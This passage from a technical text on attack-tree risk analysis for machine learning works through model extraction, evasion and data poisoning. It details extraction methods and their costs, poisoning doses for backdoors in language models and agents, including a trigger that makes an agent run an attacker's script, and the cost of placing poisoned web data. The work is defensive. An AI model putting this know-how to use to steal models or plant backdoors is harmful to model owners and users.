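In the companion paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi give each step an exploitability score, the part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that rates how easy a weakness is to use. Its maximum is about 3.9. An AND node takes the lowest score among its children, and an OR node takes the highest. Their formula for a group of preconditions treats the group as an OR. This suits their main example, which has several ways to hijack a user's prompts, but not poisoning, which requires all three of its conditions. If access to the data scored 1.2 and the other two conditions scored 3.9 each, the correct result would be 1.2, but the formula would give 3.9. This does not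 affect the published results, because the paper does not score any of the three conditions.

The AND version should not treat weak filtering as a requirement. Weak filtering makes poisoning easier, but altered data may look normal enough to pass a good filter. The data must survive filtering, but it can do so in either way, so the tree above has an OR at that point. An analyst who made weak filtering a strict requirement would wrongly conclude that any good filter stops all poisoning.

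### Extraction

- Obtain a copy of the model (OR)
  - Copy it through its answers (SAND)
    - Get access to send queries (OR)
      - Open a customer account: open access
      - Steal a customer's access key: intrusion
    - Send the queries and record the answers: open access
    - Turn the answers into a model (OR)
      - Train an imitation on them: statistical
      - Solve for the parameters: statistical
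  - Steal the stored weights (SAND)
    - Break into the place where the owner keeps them: intrusion
    - Copy the file out: intrusion

The query route is an ordered AND because the attacker needs access before sending queries and answers before building the copy. But the last two steps often overlap. An attacker may train a rough copy, find cases where its predictions are uncertain, and send more queries about those cases. An attack tree has no loops, so the analyst has to treat all the rounds as one pass through the steps.

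There are two ways to turn answers into a model. Training an imitation works for almost any kind of model, but the result is approximate. Solving for the parameters can be exact when the model is simple. Suppose that a lender's model computes a score from 20 numbers about an applicant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*

The attacker first submits an applicant for whom every *x* is 0, and the answer is *b*. Next the attacker sets *x*₁ to 1 and leaves the rest at 0, which returns *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* gives *w*₁. Repeating this for the other 19 numbers reveals the whole model in 21 queries. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", each answer contains much less information and the attacker needs many more queries. Large neural networks do not reduce to one short set of equations, so training an imitation is usually more practical.

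Stealing the weights involves no machine learning. Nagaraja and Bahsi list misconfigured storage, exposed interfaces and overly generous permissions as common ways to reach a model's files. This route belongs in the same tree as the query route because both give the attacker a copy of the model, and the stolen copy is usually more accurate. A company that looked only at the query route might limit each customer to 1,000 queries a day but leave the weights in a badly protected folder.

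Stealing the weights and imitating the model reach the same root only if an approximate copy is good enough. Oliynyk and colleagues use the term fidelity for how closely the copy's answers match the target's, and note that other researchers call this agreement or similarity. An imitation has lower fidelity than stolen weights, which match the target perfectly, so the root should specify what the attacker wants the copy for.

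The hospital study shows how a condition can end up too high in a tree. In the companion paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi group poisoning, replacement and extraction under "model tampering". All three require that the attacker gain access to the model's files or outputs and that nobody verify the model's integrity, for example with a digital signature. The integrity condition makes sense for replacement, because a signature would reveal that someone had swapped the file. But a signature does not stop a thief from copying the file or a customer from sending queries, so the condition belongs under replacement alone.

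### Extraction as a step toward evasion

A competitor may want a copy of the model for its own sake, but *Fraternal Twins* (2017) notes that extraction can also supply the surrogate for an evasion attack. The evasion tree therefore includes the whole query branch of the extraction tree as the step "copy the target through its answers", and both trees include "steal the stored weights". Poisoning and evasion also overlap, because a backdoor does nothing until someone delivers an input containing its pattern.

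If an analyst joins the trees, these common branches become shared nodes, and the bottom-up procedure can give a wrong result. Suppose the shop's attacker wants both to copy the filter and to get a banned image past it. The copy needs an account ($10) and a surrogate ($300), so it costs $310. The cheapest way to get the image past the filter is poisoning, at $100. The bottom-up procedure adds the two costs to get $410.

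But an attacker who has already paid for the copy can use it to alter the image. The only further expense is $20 for the transfer step, so the real minimum is $330. The procedure overstates the cost by $80 and picks the wrong plan, because poisoning is the cheapest way past the filter only for an attacker who doesn't already have a copy.

The calculation assumes that the same copy serves both purposes, which may not be true. An imitation that agrees with the filter on 80 percent of pictures might be good enough for preparing altered images but useless as a product to sell. A shared leaf has only one value, so if the two goals need copies of different quality, the analyst should use two leaves and record that both depend on the same training run. An attacker may also not need a copy of the target at all, because a model trained on similar data can be close enough, so the evasion tree includes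 extraction as only one of two ways to get a surrogate.

### When to stop refining

In most trees, "find an alteration that fools the surrogate" should be a single leaf, because researchers measure how often the whole procedure works. An analyst could divide it further into "choose a starting image", "calculate which pixels matter most", "change them slightly" and "repeat", but each of these steps is almost certain to run, and none has a meaningful success rate of its own.

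"Poison the filter" would be too coarse as a leaf. It combines getting pictures into the shop's data, which depends on the shop's security, with the backdoor's effect, which depends on how the filter learns. Assessing these two parts takes different evidence, and different people can address them.

Mauri and Damiani ask whether a threat is atomic or composite, meaning it depends on further conditions. Nagaraja and Bahsi use a more concrete rule. They match each leaf to an entry in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, and use its published scores. If no entry matches a new kind of attack on language models, they use the scores of a similar vulnerability and record their reasons.

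The catalog is a sensible stopping point for intrusion leaves but not for most statistical ones. A catalog entry describes a flaw in a particular product, which the maker can often fix with an update. The tendency of an image classifier to misjudge altered pictures is not a flaw of that sort, and how easy it is to exploit depends on the model, the picture and the number of tries. A more general rule is to stop when someone could measure the step or put a price on it without having to measure the rest of the attack. The four kinds of leaf call for different evidence:

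| Kind of leaf | Example | Where a number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Open a customer account | Price lists, terms of service |
| Intrusion | Change data in storage | Penetration tests, incident records |
| Owner | Retrain the model | The owner's schedule |
| Statistical | The model learns to react to the pattern | An experiment on the model or a similar one |

The analyst should also check which leaves an experiment covers. In many poisoning experiments, the researchers put the altered samples straight into the training set. Their success rate belongs on the leaf "the model learns to react to the pattern" and does not measure access or filtering. If the researchers filtered the samples first and counted every sample set that failed the filter as a failed attack, their success rate covers both filtering and learning. The analyst should then merge those two leaves, because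 a separate probability for filtering would count it twice.

### Published trees

Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, combine attack trees with risk analysis for machine learning systems in general. They describe a system's architecture and assets under several operating scenarios, then consider attacks on the system's confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. They regard rating the risk at each node as one of the most important steps toward rating the whole attack. They review academic papers to support their findings, and summarize the attacks and their root causes.

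A literature review is good evidence that an attack is possible and that the analyst has not missed a well-known route. It is weaker evidence for the numbers in the tree. Published experiments use different models and data and allow the attacker different resources, so a review cannot establish how likely a leaf is to succeed against a particular system. Estimating that likelihood requires a test on the system or something close to it.

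Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, adapts Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, which is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani applied STRIDE-AI to a solar energy company that wanted to predict equipment failures. Sensors at its power stations send readings to the company's platform, which passes them to a separate machine learning platform for training and prediction.

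They drew simplified threat trees for two of the system's assets, the stream of training data and the trained model. In the spoofing tree for the training data, the attacker poses as one platform to the other, for instance with a stolen password. Every step is ordinary intrusion. The tampering tree for the same data has two main branches:

- Tamper with the training data (OR)
  - Inject false readings, with random or chosen labels
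  - Change the labels on genuine readings

The company's data loggers digitally sign the readings they collect, so Mauri and Damiani delete the injection branch. The modification branch remains because the company adds the labels, which tell the model what to learn from each reading, later on its own platform, and the loggers' signatures do not cover them. Injection and modification are worth separating in this system because the existing signatures stop only injection.

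Deleting the whole branch removes slightly too much, though. A signature shows which logger sent a reading but not that the reading is true, so someone who interferes with a sensor before the logger signs its data can still inject false readings with valid signatures. This attack is the leaf for taking over a device that provides data in the poisoning tree above.

The third tree concerns tampering with the trained model. An attacker with access to the remote platform could move the model from a GPU to a slower CPU, which doubles the delay and makes its predictions out of date. This attack isn't evasion, poisoning or extraction, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the model learned.

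Mauri and Damiani score threats with DREAD, which rates each one from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The average scores are 4.0 for spoofing, 4.4 for tampering with the data and 5.2 for tampering with the model, all "medium risk". They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and use them only for a quick preliminary assessment. Each score applies to a whole threat, so the leaves have no costs or probabilities. The tampering tree ends when the attacker has changed the labels. It has no leaf for the effect on the model, and no figure for how many labels the attacker would have to change before the model started to miss failing equipment.

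## What counts as success, and at what budget

How many labels an attacker would have to change in the solar company's data depends on how badly the model has to perform afterwards. Making it miss one more failure a year takes fewer changed labels than making it miss half of all failures. The effort needed for attacks that steal a model or alter photographs also depends on what counts as success.

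### A leaf as one point on a surface

Suppose an attacker wants to copy the shop's image filter. The table shows invented chances that the copy reaches a given fidelity, measured as the share of pictures on which it agrees with the filter:

| Queries | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

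In the shop tree, the step "train a surrogate on the filter's answers" has a cost of $300 and a probability of 0.8. These values correspond to the top left entry if 10,000 queries cost $100 and training the surrogate costs another $200. Two other analysts could assign the same step probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95 without disagreeing about any fact.

In general, let *D*(*b*) be the degree of success that an attack reaches once the attacker has spent a budget *b*. It varies between attempts, because attackers choose different queries and because training a model involves chance. The probability of reaching at least degree *t* is

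*S*(*t*, *b*) = probability that *D*(*b*) ≥ *t*

*S* gives the probability that an attack succeeds as a function of the threshold *t* and the budget *b*. A leaf in an ordinary attack tree records that probability for only one pair of values. The probability never increases as *t* rises, and it never decreases as *b* rises, provided the attacker can leave some of the budget unused.

### Success criteria for the three attacks

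An evasion experiment has to define which mistakes count as success. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts, while in a targeted attack the model must give the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are at least as hard, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The two are the same for the shop's filter, which can only answer "banned" or "allowed".

The other decision is how far the attacker may change the input. A common rule limits the change to each pixel, for example to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256. Loosening the limit makes the attack easier, so the limit is a threshold too. It stands in for what the attacker needs, which in the shop's case is that buyers can still recognize the goods. A seller can add a colored border or a large caption without putting off buyers, so an experiment with a strict pixel limit may understate this attacker's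 chances.

Poisoning needs several measurements at once. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They measured three things:

- attack success rate: how often the model switches when the trigger is present
- clean accuracy: how often it stays in English when the trigger is absent
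- near-trigger accuracy: how often it stays in English after a phrase that only resembles the trigger

A model that always writes German has an attack success rate of 100 percent, but its owner would notice at once. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs all three figures to be high. If the attacker only wants to make the model worse, the loss of ordinary accuracy measures the attack's success.

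For extraction, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy, which is how well the copy performs the task, from fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original's. If the shop's filter misjudges 10 percent of pictures and the copy misjudges a different 10 percent, both are 90 percent accurate but they agree on only 80 percent of pictures. A competitor who wants a working filter cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants a surrogate for evasion needs fidelity, including a match on the filter's mistakes. The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers call fidelity "extraction accuracy", as Oliynyk and colleagues found.

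*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes between copying a model's general abilities, copying one chosen ability, and recovering its parameters or architecture. For parameters, success is measured by the numerical error between the recovered and true values.

Even fidelity has no single scale. For a classifier, it is usually the share of matching labels. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses *R*², a measure of fit for numerical outputs, and gives its results for a fixed budget of 500 queries. Studies of language models often compare the wording of answers. A fidelity of 0.8 on one of these scales doesn't mean the same as 0.8 on another, so an analyst can't combine a threshold from one study with a success rate from another that uses a different scale.

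### What extraction costs

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on five of its models that were on sale on January 1, 2024. The attack recovers a model's width and its last layer. The last layer is a large matrix, which the model multiplies by a list of *h* internal numbers to get a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The number *h* is the width. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all derive from the same *h* numbers. Once the attacker has collected the scores for more than *h* different prompts, each further list is therefore a combination of earlier ones. The attacker counts the independent lists to find the width, and uses the same data to compute the matrix, up to a transformation that the attack cannot determine.

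OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers rebuilt the full list of scores by pushing four tokens at a time into the top five and comparing them with a fixed fifth token.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
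| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices are out of date. The attack recovered only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others.

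"Find the width" works very well as a leaf in an attack tree. In tests on an open model with a width of 2,048, the attack failed to identify the width from fewer than 2,048 lists of scores but succeeded with slightly more. Success depends on whether the budget passes a single threshold, so an analyst who knows that threshold can mark the leaf "done" or "not done" without losing information.

The unit of the budget also matters. In the table, finding the width took fewer than 40 million queries for either GPT-3.5 model, but cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. If a service limits queries per minute, the attacker may run out of time before running out of money.

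*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks, which try to imitate a whole model, and ran four of them with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started as a Llama model with 8 billion. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the target's answers. SODA trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the solution from each answer, and QEDKS generates follow-up questions as it goes.

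Accuracy in the next table is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity is a text-similarity score averaged over 3,000 prompts. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated texts score roughly 0.

| Attack | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 61.1% / 60.5% | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% / 61.1% / 61.4% | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
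| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 61.1% / 56.3% | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 59.1% / 57.7% | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

More queries often made the copy worse. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's copy was highly repetitive, and its fidelity had fallen by more than half while its accuracy hardly changed. A larger budget still can't hurt the attacker, who can train one copy on 100 of the answers and another on all of them, then keep the better one. To choose between them, the attacker has to set aside some of the target's answers as a test. The leaf's curve should therefore show the best copy so far, which never gets worse, and the analyst should record the assumption that the attacker tests the copies.

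The accuracy figures also need a baseline, because the useful figure is the gain over the starting model. All four copies scored about 60 percent after only 100 queries, probably because the 8-billion-parameter starting model, which anyone can download, could already do most of the tasks. An analyst who wrote "100 queries yield a copy with 61 percent accuracy" would credit the theft with ability that the attacker already had.

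Results also depend on the pair of models. In separate experiments, Liu and colleagues paired a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions. With 1,000 queries, SeqKD's fidelity was −0.019, compared with 0.337 for the Llama pair.

The way the owner trained the target also affects how easily it can be copied. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022, *Careful What You Wish For*) tested image classifiers trained to resist evasion. Copies of these classifiers reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary ones, with less than three quarters of the queries. If an owner hardens a model against evasion, the analyst may have to revise the extraction leaves.

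### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

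Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

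For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have to supply about 600 times as much text. The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

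*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for a backdoor in an AI agent, but with a larger dose. The study covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and counts a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate is at least 90 percent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49 percent of the data, they were near the threshold, where the outcome depended on the random seed. Larger doses made installation more likely but did not make an installed backdoor stronger.

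The dose also had an upper limit, because the backdoor no longer stayed hidden when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones. If the attacker needs secrecy, a higher dose can therefore lower the probability of overall success. This is another case in which the attacker would do better to use less than the full budget.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Their backdoor was also more demanding than Souly and colleagues' backdoors. It was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script when it met a trigger. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, and the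 other was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic".

With 250 poisoned documents, none of five training runs produced a working backdoor. With 2,500, four runs had attack success rates between 0 and 1.4 percent. With 50,000, three runs had rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 20.8 percent. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the differences may be largely due to chance. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, about 500,000 documents, the largest model's success rate averaged 92.7 percent with the file path and 10.5 percent with the rare marks.

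Hu and colleagues needed a larger dose than Souly and colleagues, but not thousands of times larger. Hu's documents were about 200 tokens each and Souly's were 1,680, so 2,500 of Hu's contained roughly as much text as 250 of Souly's. That much text reliably produced gibberish in Souly's study but almost never produced the malicious command in Hu's. The command was harder to learn, and the model also had to retain it through later training. Because both conditions changed together, the comparison can't show which one raised the dose.

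Neither study suggests that larger models need more poison. At the 0.1 percent dose, Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same amount of data, and the success rate with the file path rose with size, from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent. The dose of 250 was measured for one simple behavior, before the later stages of training, so it is not a general constant.

These rates measure degrees of success and are easy to confuse with probabilities. The 51.9 percent for the middle-sized model is an average of three training runs. The lowest was 24.4 percent and the highest 83.5, so the third was about 48. If the attacker needs a backdoor that works on at least 40 percent of prompts, two of the three runs succeeded. If the threshold is 50 percent, only one did. Three runs are too few to establish the probability of success, but they show how strongly it depends on the threshold.

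The rule for counting a success matters just as much. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. When they counted single tries instead, the success rate for the largest model fell from 92.7 percent to 50.9 percent.

### The price of placing the data

To convert a dose into a cost, the analyst needs to know what it takes to get one document or picture into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of one method. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains in those addresses have expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each dataset examined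 for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 pictures.

The researchers then simulated an attack on LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned pictures. They chose pictures with suitable captions on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and replaced them only in their own copy of the dataset. The attack worked 60 percent of the time when the goal was to make the trained model give one particular image a chosen wrong label. With the same number of poisoned pictures and at the same cost, it worked more than 90 percent of the time when the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe. Six of the datasets in the study have since adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended, so the old prices no longer apply to users who run those checks.

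For text, an attacker can post comments on web pages and hope that they end up in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that about 0.13 percent of such comments do. If each comment has a probability *p* of inclusion, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents must post about *n*/*p* comments. Applying this to the doses above gives:

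| Poisoned documents wanted | Comments to post |
|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 50,000 | 38 million |
| 500,000 | 385 million |

Graf and colleagues consider it feasible to comment on 100,000 to 1 million pages automatically. That range covers the dose that worked for gibberish, although a comment of 1,680 tokens is unusually long and might have a different chance of inclusion. The half-million documents behind the 92.7 percent figure are far beyond that range.

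The poisoning tree had separate leaves for getting altered data into the training set and for the model learning from it. Both leaves must assume the same dose, meaning the number of altered documents, because the model can learn only from the documents that get in. If an analyst estimates the cost of placing 250 documents but uses a success rate measured with 500,000, the tree describes an attack that nobody can carry out. To compare doses, the analyst can draw a complete branch for each one and join the branches with an OR.

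### When a higher threshold changes the cheapest branch

The choice of threshold can reverse what a defender should conclude from a tree. The attacker who wants a copy of the shop's filter can train one for $200, plus $10 for an account and one cent per query. The attacker can also steal the stored weights for $2,500, which gives a fidelity of 100 percent.

Suppose the analyst counts imitation as successful at the smallest budget in the invented table that gives at least an even chance of reaching the threshold:

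| Fidelity threshold | Queries needed | Cost of imitation | Cost of stealing the weights | Cheaper branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | $310 | $2,500 | Imitation |
| 90% | 100,000 | $1,210 | $2,500 | Imitation |
| 95% | 1,000,000 | $10,210 | $2,500 | Stealing the weights |

The shop should first limit queries if the threshold is 80 percent, but first protect the folder with the weights if it is 95 percent.

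The required probability of success, set here at an even chance, is a second threshold, and changing it can also change which attack is cheaper. If the analyst requires a probability of at least 0.75, reaching 90 percent fidelity takes a million queries instead of 100,000, and stealing the weights is already cheaper at that fidelity.

The analyst has to set either threshold according to what the attacker wants the copy for, which is usually the step above the leaf in the tree, because the measurements alone can't determine it. If the purpose is uncertain, the analyst should at least check whether a different threshold would change which branch is cheapest.

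### Four ways to handle degrees of success

#### A fixed threshold

The simplest fix is to write the threshold and the budget into the leaf's name, for example "obtain a copy with at least 80 percent fidelity using 10,000 queries". The leaf is then a yes-or-no step, and every method for ordinary attack trees works unchanged.

Under a fixed threshold of 80 percent fidelity, a copy with 79 percent counts as a complete failure, while copies with 80 and 99 percent count as equally good. This matters little for a leaf such as "find the width", where partial success has little value, or for the backdoors in *SilentCall*, which didn't get stronger with more poison once they were installed. It matters more for imitation, where quality varies more gradually and a fixed threshold discards much of what the experiment measured.

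#### Several leaves for several degrees

The analyst can instead use separate leaves for "at least 80 percent", "at least 90 percent" and "at least 95 percent". These leaves are not independent, because a copy that reaches 95 percent has also reached 80. With a million queries, the invented table gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.57. If the analyst joins them with an OR and calculates total success probability as though they were independent, the result is

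1 − 0.05 × 0.24 × 0.43 = 0.995

The true chance of reaching at least 80 percent is 0.95, so the calculation makes failure look about ten times rarer than it is.

Splitting the thresholds into conditional steps avoids the error. The leaves become "reach 80 percent" (0.95), "get from 80 to 90" (0.8) and "get from 90 to 95" (0.75). A goal that needs 80 percent uses only the first leaf. A goal that needs 95 percent joins all three with an AND, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.57, the correct probability.

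Using a separate leaf for each degree of success at each budget keeps the degrees distinct, but the tree grows quickly. Three degrees at three budgets require nine leaves instead of one. If several goals share these leaves, the bottom-up procedure may no longer be correct. The tree also doesn't show differences that fall between the chosen degrees.

#### Degree as damage

A better copy usually does the owner more harm, so the analyst can turn fidelity into damage. Suppose the shop would lose $2,000 from a copy with 80 percent fidelity, $5,000 from one with 90 percent, $12,000 from one with 95 percent and $15,000 from the stolen weights. Using the costs above, the attacker's undominated options are:

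| Option | Attacker's cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation at 80% | $310 | $2,000 |
| Imitation at 90% | $1,210 | $5,000 |
| Stolen weights | $2,500 | $15,000 |

The analyst can rule out imitation at 95 percent because it costs more than stealing the weights and does less damage. They no longer have to choose a threshold, and the table shows where the attacker would switch from one branch to the other.

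The difficulty is converting fidelity, lost accuracy and a backdoor's success rate to one scale of harm, and these estimates may be less reliable than the measurements. Among the attribute domains that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list, maximum damage takes the larger value at an OR and adds values at an AND. Adding can overstate the total, since two stolen copies of the same filter don't do twice the harm of one.

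They also point out that an attacker who completes every step does more damage than any minimal attack. Considering only minimal attacks is therefore enough to find the minimum cost, but it can miss the worst-case damage. Damage is a better measure for final goals than for intermediate steps. If the attacker wants a copy of the model only to prepare an evasion attack, the copy does no harm by itself, and its quality matters because it changes the probability that the next step succeeds.

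#### The whole curve

The last option is to fix the degree but keep the budget open, so that a leaf holds a curve instead of a number. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe such curves over time. Each is a distribution function *F*(*x*), the probability that the attacker has completed a step by time *x*, and together they form an attribute domain. At an OR, the new curve takes the higher of the children's values at each *x*, because an attacker with a deadline picks the route most likely to meet it. At an AND, it multiplies the children's values at each *x*, because independent steps that run in parallel must both finish by then. The distributive law holds at every *x*, so the bottom-up procedure works.

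An AND node has to be calculated differently when the budget is measured in queries instead of time. Two steps that run in parallel can use the same hours, but a query used on one step is no longer available for the other. Suppose each of two steps succeeds with probability 0.5 after 500 units of effort and 0.8 after 1,000, and has no chance with fewer than 500. If the units are hours and the steps run in parallel, the attacker completes both within 1,000 hours with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the units are queries and the attacker has 1,000 in total, each step must get 500, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Applying the rule for time to queries would make the attack look more than twice as likely to succeed as it is.

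For queries or money, the value at an AND is therefore the best result over all ways of dividing the budget:

*F*(*b*) = maximum of *F*₁(*b*₁) × *F*₂(*b*₂), over all *b*₁ + *b*₂ = *b*

The OR still takes the higher value at each budget, assuming the attacker spends the whole budget on one route. The distributive law holds again under these rules. The existing algorithm for computing a Pareto front of cost and probability therefore works here, except that each leaf starts with a list of cost-probability pairs, one for each measured budget, instead of a single pair.

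The surrogate route in the shop tree shows what this adds. The account ($10, 0.5) and transfer ($20, 0.4) keep their values, while the leaf for the surrogate now holds the three pairs for a fidelity of at least 80 percent:

| Spent on the surrogate | Chance of a good enough surrogate | Cost of the whole route | Chance that the whole route works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.80 | $330 | 0.16 |
| $1,200 | 0.90 | $1,230 | 0.18 |
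| $10,200 | 0.95 | $10,230 | 0.19 |

Spending about thirty times as much raises the chance of success by only three percentage points, because the account and the transfer still limit it. This would not be visible if the leaf had only a single number.

The rule for dividing a budget assumes that the attacker divides it in advance, but a real attacker can decide after seeing how many queries the earlier steps used. Suppose an attacker with 10 queries must first complete a step that takes either 1 query or 9, with equal probability. After that, method A needs one query and works 40 percent of the time, while method B needs nine queries and always works. An attacker who commits to method A in advance succeeds with probability 0.4, and one who commits to method B succeeds with probability 0.5. An attacker who chooses after the first step can use B when nine queries remain and A when one remains,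 and so succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

If the analyst allows for this flexibility, the distributive law fails. Choosing the route first and then combining the steps gives 0.5, while choosing separately for each remaining budget gives 0.7. The higher figure better describes a careful attacker, but the tree's value now depends on how the analyst groups its steps.

Curves also require much more data. Liu and colleagues tested three budgets, and Hu and colleagues could run each of their smaller doses only once. Curves take more calculation too, since an AND of two leaves with ten pairs each has up to 100 combinations before the analyst discards the dominated ones.

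The curve still depends on a fixed degree, and this can distort the result when a better copy helps with the next step. Suppose surrogates with a fidelity between 80 and 90 percent transfer with probability 0.4, those with 90 percent or more transfer with probability 0.7, and worse ones never do. With 100,000 queries, the invented table puts 30 percent of surrogates in the middle group and 60 percent in the top group. The route then works with probability

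0.5 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27

A threshold of 80 percent with the lower transfer rate gives 0.18, and a threshold of 90 percent with the higher rate gives 0.21. Both are too low. The first applies the lower rate even to the best surrogates, and the second leaves out surrogates that would sometimes have worked. To get 0.27, the analyst needs the transfer rate at each level of fidelity and has to treat the surrogate and its transfer as one leaf.

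## What the probability on a leaf measures

Even with the threshold and the budget fixed, a leaf's probability can be a fraction of several different things. In experiments, it is usually a fraction of pictures or prompts. A security team may use a fraction of attempts or whole campaigns, and records of past crimes give a fraction of attackers.

### Four fractions for one attack

Suppose researchers test an image-altering attack on the shop's filter. The filter crops each upload at random before classifying it, so it may reject an altered picture once and accept the same picture the next time. The researchers alter 1,000 pictures of banned goods and upload each one up to 50 times. The filter accepts 300 of them at least once, so the attack works on 30 percent of pictures within 50 uploads.

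A seller wants to get a particular picture of a knife past the filter. The seller must first open a trade account, which works half the time, and is then willing to upload an altered version of the picture 60 times. Each upload has a 5 percent chance of getting through. If the uploads succeed or fail independently, the whole campaign succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) = 0.48.

Of every 100 sellers who try to get banned goods past the filter, 99 photograph the goods in a plain box and one alters the image.

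| Quantity | Fraction of what | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | Pictures the researchers tested | 0.30 |
| Chance per attempt | Uploads of the knife picture | 0.05 |
| Chance per campaign | Campaigns to get the knife picture accepted this way | 0.48 |
| Frequency of use | Sellers who try to get past the filter by any method | 0.01 |

All four numbers are correct, and the largest is 48 times the smallest. The right value for the leaf "alter the picture until the filter accepts it" is a fifth number, 0.95, which is the chance that 60 uploads succeed once the seller has the account. The AND node above the leaf then multiplies this value by the probability of opening an account. An analyst who wrote 0.48 at the leaf would include that probability twice and get 0.24.

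Researchers most often publish the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds. This is a fair estimate for a leaf if the attacker's picture resembles the test pictures and the attacker has the same budget, but it can be badly wrong for a particular picture. If the filter did not crop at random, a given altered picture would always pass or always fail, and 0.30 would only be the share of pictures that pass. An attacker who can choose which goods to photograph would succeed more often than that, and one who has to use a difficult picture would succeed less often.

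Frequency of use is attractive because it is easy to find in records of past attacks. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) takes its leaf values from ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques that the nonprofit MITRE compiles from real intrusions. A technique's value is the number of times campaigns used it for a given goal, such as getting into a network, divided by the number of uses of all techniques for that goal. If one campaign got in with technique A and another used both A and B, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3.

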